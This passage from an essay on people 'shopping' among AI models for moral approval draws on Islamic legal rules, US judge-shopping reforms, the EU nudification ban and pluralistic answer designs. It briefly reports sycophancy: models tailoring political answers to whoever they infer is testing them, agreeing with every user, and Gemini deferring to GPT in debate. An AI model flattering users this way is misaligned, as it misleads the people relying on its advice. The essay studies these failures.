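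In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat lasting moral disagreement as normal. They want communities to customise AI systems, and those who govern AI to manage conflict instead of seeking moral unity. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks how communities with different ideas of a good life could become real authors of the models that serve them.

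R Street Institute's *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System* goes further and welcomes general-purpose models that develop different moral temperaments, within the law, partly through feedback from their users. The same kind of learning drives the spiral, but R Street sees the resulting differences as protection, because a moral flaw shared by all models would affect everyone, while models with different values could expose one another's mistakes.

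This defence works best for advisers that are open about their values. R Street describes Magisterium AI, which stays within Catholic teaching, and Rebbe.io, which relies on rabbinic sources. Their users know which tradition an answer comes from and can expect answers from other traditions to differ. The defence works less well for a model that agrees with every user without disclosing it. Dissenters may feel supported by such a model, but the majority never learns from it what the dissenters think.

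Users also need to hear from more than one adviser to benefit from a variety of them. In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), the political economist Andrew Hall says that a choice of models would keep any one company from dictating values to everyone, but asks whether it is good if the chosen model "only tells you things you already believe". In this respect, a user who shops around and reads several models' objections may be better off than one who stays with a single model.

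### How to test the two arguments

Researchers could repeat the training experiment with moral dilemmas. They would need ratings from real people in communities with different moral views, audiences split closer to 60/40, and pairs of copies trained on the same audience to measure how much copies differ by chance. They could also track the moral advice of successive versions of the leading models, as in the proposed test for a race to the permissive, to see whether those models are moving apart.

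Such tests should vary the information a model has about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that the political lean models show in standard tests partly reflects who they infer is testing them. If tests don't vary this information, researchers could mistake a change in how a model tailors its answers for a change in its values.

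Even if models did move apart, that would not show whether people had become worse at reasoning together. An experiment could test this with pairs of people who disagree about a decision they must make jointly, like the sisters. The researchers would randomly assign each pair to one of four conditions:

- Both people use the same model, which gives them the same advice.
- Each person uses a model that matches their own moral outlook.
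- Both use one model that tailors its advice to each of them.
- Each uses a model that matches their outlook but also explains the best case for the other side.

Afterwards, each person would explain the other's reasons, and the other would rate the explanation's accuracy. The researchers would also record whether the pair agreed and whether people with unusual views had given them up. If the argument from public justification is right, explanations should be worse in the second and third conditions than in the first. If the case for plural advisers is right, more people should give up unusual views in the first condition, without understanding the other side any better.

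Both predictions could be correct. If people in the fourth condition kept their unusual views and also explained the other side well, models could differ in their values without making it harder for people to reason together, as long as the models told users about the disagreement.

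## Rules that limit shopping and keep choice

Giving everyone the same adviser would be the surest way to stop people shopping for moral answers, but it would also remove the benefits of having several. Jurists, courts and lawmakers have tried rules that let people choose but limit how they do it. AI companies and users could copy some of these rules.

### Conditions for taking a lenient opinion

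The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Exemption and its Ruling* (1993), also known as Resolution 70, is a compact set of such rules. It accepts exceptions for hardship, as every school of Islamic law does. It also lets people take another school's more lenient opinion, but not merely because they want to, since that would lead them to abandon their duties. They have to meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it prevents | Who could check it if the adviser is an AI model |
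|---|---|---|
| Scholars recognise the opinion and do not consider it aberrant | Relying on one eccentric authority | The model, or anyone who knows the field |
| The person needs it to escape hardship | Leniency for its own sake | The model, if the user describes the situation honestly |
| The person can judge such matters, or relies on someone who can | Choosing among opinions one does not understand | Hardly anyone, since no recognised body certifies moral advisers |
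| It does not lead to a forbidden combination of rulings | Plans that no authority would approve | A model that sees the whole plan |
| It is not a pretext for an unlawful goal | Lawful steps towards a wrongful end | A model that knows the goal |
| The person feels at ease about it | Acting against one's conscience | Only the user |

These conditions would stop the designer who wants to bill ten hours for eight hours' work, because no hardship makes the extra charge necessary. They could still help a couple in an Egyptian court who needed a second school's doctrine to stay married.

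Requiring hardship also rules out some harmless choices. A Hanafi who simply likes horse meat could not follow the Shafi'i opinion that allows it, although Ibn al-Humam saw nothing wrong with taking the least demanding opinion on each question. If AI users adopted the same rule, they could follow a permissive model only in cases of hardship, even on trivial matters.

Users can easily meet the condition about conscience for the wrong reason. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval from a chatbot made people more certain that they were in the right, so a shopper will probably feel at ease after finding a permissive model. Users would learn more by noticing how they feel about the act before they ask anyone.

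Al-Shurunbulali gives three conditions for following another school, one of which is not to pursue concessions. He reports that some jurists replaced this condition with a requirement that the opinion not be one on which a court's judgment would be overturned. An AI user could similarly ask whether a court or professional body would reject the conduct outright. That test is easier to apply than one about motives, but it rules out only very weak opinions.

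### Decisions that stay decided

Resolution 70 also lists five cases in which people may not combine rulings. Three repeat older objections to combining rulings out of desire, against a consensus, or into a whole that no jurist would approve. The other two are combining rulings to overturn a court's judgment and combining them to undo an act the person has already carried out under one jurist's opinion.

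Under these two prohibitions, the property buyer in al-Shurunbulali's example could not take a property back from his neighbour by switching legal schools. Without them, people could wait to see how a decision turned out before choosing which law had governed it, and nobody could rely on a settled transaction. The prohibitions also let some wrong decisions stand.

Other people may rely on what a user does with an AI model's verdict, even though it is not a court judgment. Suppose a user damages a friend's camera, asks a model whether they should pay for it, and promises to do so. The friend then buys a new one. If the user later asks a second model and gets the answer that the friend was careless and deserves nothing, it is too late to switch to that answer. The user could reasonably have asked the second model before making the promise, although the Talmudic rule against seeking a second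 ruling after a refusal would sometimes forbid even that. Finality matters much less when nobody else is affected, so a person who gave up meat on one model's advice can change their mind.

Codification goes further than finality by removing the choice of doctrine before a dispute begins. The Saudi legal scholar آل عابد explains in *رفع الأوهام في مسألة تتبع الرخص عند التقنين والإلزام* ("Dispelling Illusions about Pursuing Concessions in Codification and Binding") that codifiers write rulings of Islamic law as numbered articles, and the ruler obliges judges to apply them. A litigant no longer gains by finding a judge from a lenient school. But the codifiers have to choose among the schools, so critics can accuse them of pursuing concessions on everyone's behalf. An official code of moral verdicts for AI models would have the same weakness and would leave users with little choice.

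### Limits on choosing a judge

American courts have tried to limit forum shopping by restricting where people can sue and by assigning judges at random. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in TC Heartland that a patent owner could sue an American company only where it was incorporated, or where it had an established place of business and had allegedly infringed the patent. Patent owners still favoured one judge, Alan Albright in western Texas, partly because anyone who sued in Waco was sure to get him.

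In July 2022 Albright's district began assigning Waco's patent cases at random among its judges. Bloomberg Law's *The West Texas Exodus in Patent Law Didn’t Materialize* reports that his share of the district's patent cases fell from above 90 percent to 38 percent in August, still more than chance would give him. Bloomberg Law's *West Texas Still Tops Patent Venues, Even After Cases Randomized* found that 127 of 308 cases went to him after the change. It quotes law professor Paul Gugliuzza, who explained that many new cases were related to older ones and so went to the same judge.

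The district's average monthly filings fell from 82 to 64, but it remained the most popular in the country among patent owners. Random assignment within a court makes it harder to choose a judge, but people can still choose the court.

The Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, extended random assignment in March 2024. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) explains that the policy covers lawsuits that seek to block or compel government action, and has courts draw a judge from the whole district instead of one local division. This gives up some local convenience, but a committee of the conference argued that hearing a case at the nearest courthouse matters less when the ruling could affect a whole state or the nation.

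The policy has no strong means of enforcement. The Judicial Conference acknowledges in its guidance that district courts have discretion over how they assign cases. Mead, in *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law*, considers the policy unremarkable because every federal court already assigns cases randomly by default, with exceptions for related cases and nearby courthouses. A senator and a few judges nevertheless objected to it.

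Limited early evidence suggests that neither the 2024 policy nor a 2025 Supreme Court decision restricting nationwide orders has curbed shopping for courts or for individual judges. The evidence comes from a study of lawsuits over immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026). Liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for courts, but only conservatives shopped for judges. Klerman and Klerman recommend assigning cases of national importance at random across the whole country. A Senate Republican has introduced a bill against judge shopping, but court observers expect it to make little difference, according to Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

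A service could assign moral questions to AI models in the same way. If only one of five models would approve of an act, a user who knows which one could choose it and get approval every time, but random assignment would reduce the chance to one in five. The service would have a gap like the one for related cases, because follow-up questions need to go to the same model and a user could add a new question to an old conversation with a permissive one. The user could also leave the service and ask any model directly.

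Random assignment would therefore work best for people who want to restrain themselves, or in an organisation that controls which tools its staff use. A hospital, for instance, could send its doctors' ethical questions to a randomly chosen model and keep the first answer on file. For private users, the main drawback is losing an adviser they trust. A Catholic, for example, may not want a utilitarian's advice. Users could reduce this problem by listing the models whose values they accept and rolling a die to choose one.

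### A legal floor for every provider

A law that binds all providers limits what shoppers can find without restricting which models they use. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers "nudification" apps, which make clothed people in photographs appear naked.

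The ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act. It forbids providers to offer a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes. Users break the rule only if they use a system for that purpose. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish pictures or images made with the person's explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or, for companies, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

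Such a floor also limits what people can do by combining permissions from different models, because all the models share the same requirement. If every model had to insist on a warning before dismissal, the manager who wanted to dismiss an employee could not piece together a plan that left out the warning. However, a single provider beyond the law's reach would make such a plan possible again.

Small providers are hard to regulate. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, where a page about a named person links to image-generating tools.

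Most of the harm was on small, often offshore sites, but the EU's strongest duties for platforms apply only to the largest ones. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. Their audit came out before the ban applied, so it shows where enforcement will be difficult, not whether the ban works. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

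The ban regulates what a system produces, not its moral opinions. A chat assistant would not violate it by telling a user that making such an image is harmless, as long as it refused to make one. A legal minimum like this can stop people from shopping for a tool that will do something, but does much less to stop them from shopping for a moral answer.

Pooling users' feedback would change the models' verdicts themselves. In Törnberg and colleagues' experiment, pooling nearly eliminated the differences between copies of a model, so it could slow any drift between models that now learn from separate audiences. But it would not remove differences that come from companies' own choices, and rival companies would have to share data about their users. Minority views could also lose influence over every model at once.

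### Making the alternatives visible

Published value documents, such as Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, let people choose an adviser for its principles before they have a question to ask. They can also help a shopper guess which model will say yes, just as the known doctrines of Cairo's judges helped people guess which judge would. Models do not always follow these documents, so they are an imperfect guide for either purpose.

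A model's answer can also describe the disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.

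This gives the user every respectable permission in a single reply, along with the objections. The permissions may make shopping easier, and al-Shatibi would say that a person free to choose among those answers is bound by none of them. But the objections should make an undecided person less confident in a permission. In the earlier example of advisers who are right 70 percent of the time, someone who sees one permission and four refusals together should be only 7 percent confident that the act is acceptable, compared with 70 percent for someone who sees the permission alone.

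To have this effect, the answer must show how much support each view has. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for false balance, in which a weak view looks as strong as a good one, but they note that language models struggled to express certainty accurately. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable. If developers decide this privately, they can exclude a minority's view from every reply without users noticing.

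*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes chatbots that answer a question through several personas at once, each with a different perspective. The paper reviews other research and argues that a single polished answer discourages people from comparing views or looking for gaps. It acknowledges that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic AI with automated measures or expert ratings rather than by studying real users. The personas usually run on one model, so they may share its blind spots.

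Free Systems considers three versions of this idea for political questions. A chatbot could answer first and then offer further analysis from a declared point of view, but users might never accept the offer. It could show two answers side by side, but someone must choose which two, and users may dislike the extra reading. Or it could have users pick a persona before they ask. That makes the choice explicit, but it is a nuisance for people who rarely discuss politics, and users might forget what they picked or hear only their own side.

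Choosing an AI persona after reading each one's verdict on a moral question is shopping, while choosing one beforehand is more like joining a school of law. People who could preview ChatGPT's arguments tended to pick the ones they found agreeable, so an interface should show the reasons on each side in full instead of a menu of conclusions. Some users may welcome this. Free Systems reports that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both groups liked neutral answers best.

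Users also need a real option to turn personalisation off. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), an online platform that offers recommendations with and without profiling should present both options equally and not nudge users towards profiling. If a user turns profiling off, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them. The same rules would suit a chat assistant that adapts its moral advice to what it remembers about a user.

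### Rules for one person

Users can adopt some rules without waiting for companies or governments. These rules follow from the evidence on how models and people behave, but trials are needed to find out whether they restrain someone who wants to shop for answers.

The simplest rule is to choose the adviser before the question arises. This removes the extra chances of getting permission that come from asking several models. The chosen model may be wrong, but a user can allow for this by switching models whenever they find a good reason, as long as the switch applies only to future questions.

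People who want a second opinion could get the second model's verdict before mentioning the first, then show it the first model's reasons and ask what they leave out. They should do this after an approval as well as after a refusal, without revealing which answer they hope for. Following the Tosafot and telling the second model at the start what the first one said can backfire, because some models defer too easily to another model's answer, as Gemini often did when it debated GPT.

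Another rule is to apply the verdict to other people. The designer could ask whether a plumber may charge them for ten hours after working eight. If the answer changes when the designer is the one paying, the first verdict depended on who benefited. Users can also retell a quarrel from the other person's side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that a model would sometimes have backed either party, in which case its approval is worth little to either of them.

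Finally, a user can ask for the strongest objection to what they want to do. Even a permissive model can usually supply one, since all six models in Pradhan and colleagues' tests produced good arguments for either side on request. This takes one more message and no second model. The user then has to answer the objection, ideally in writing, because it is easy to read an argument and dismiss it. An objection based on values the user rejects may only harden their view, so it helps to ask for one based on values they already hold.

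### Monitoring and privacy

Many of the old rules relied on a community that could see what the shopper was doing. Egyptian families who used a second school's doctrine went before a judge, often with eminent jurists present. A sage who knew his colleagues might hear that one of them had already ruled. When a person consults several AI models at home, nobody else is there to see it, and no single company sees the whole search.

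Companies could share records to detect people who take one question from model to model, but they would mostly catch the wrong users. Suppose one user in ten is a shopper who asks up to five independent advisers and stops at the first approval, while everyone else always asks two. Each adviser approves the act 30 percent of the time. If the companies flag everyone whose first answer is a refusal and whose last is an approval, they will flag 53 percent of the shoppers and 21 percent of the others. Because the others outnumber the shoppers nine to one, only 22 percent of the people they flag will be shoppers.

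The shared records would also contain some of people's most private thoughts. A woman wondering whether to leave a violent husband, or a believer who has started to doubt, may ask an AI model because nobody they know will find out. If they expect somebody to compare their conversations, they may not ask.

European rules on more serious harms already limit such surveillance. The regulation on nudification apps suggests that providers who control a system could track and report misuse, but only if they fully comply with privacy law. The EDPB considers the safety of children online a major concern, yet it advises platforms to avoid age checks that identify users unambiguously. Preventing adults from finding an easy verdict on a family quarrel is a weaker reason to identify everyone than protecting children, so it does not justify doing so either.

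A record that only the user can see would be less intrusive. Software on a person's own device could note that they had already asked two models about the same bill and show them the earlier objections. This would help people who shop without quite noticing and later remember only the approval, though people determined to shop could switch it off.

When a person uses AI advice as an excuse, others could also ask to see the person's other AI conversations on the subject. Similarly, in American courts, a defendant who argues that a lawyer approved their conduct generally cannot keep the rest of that lawyer's advice on the subject secret. If the manager defends the dismissal by citing a model's approval, the employer could ask for every conversation about it, including the refusals. The manager could hide some of them only by lying. People who never cite the advice would keep their privacy.

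### How high a common floor should be

A floor that covers more and more questions eventually becomes a single moral authority. Resolution 70 allows those who write rules for everyone to adopt a lenient opinion on a public matter only if it serves a benefit that Islamic law recognises and competent scholars, known for their piety, have reached it together. This guards against one official's preferences but does not protect people who reject the scholars' shared assumptions.

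The EU's lawmakers accept that their ban on intimate images interferes with freedom of expression, and they justify it partly by its narrow scope. The ban protects identifiable people who have not consented, and an inspector can usually test whether a system produces the forbidden images without reading anyone's private conversations. People who disagree about sexual morality can still agree that nobody should make such images of them without their consent.

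By contrast, a rule that forbade AI models from approving of assisted dying would settle a question on which thoughtful people disagree. Patients who found the official answer unconvincing would have no other model to ask. A rule about white lies would be even harder to justify, since many white lies hurt nobody and regulators would have to judge advice about ordinary conversations.
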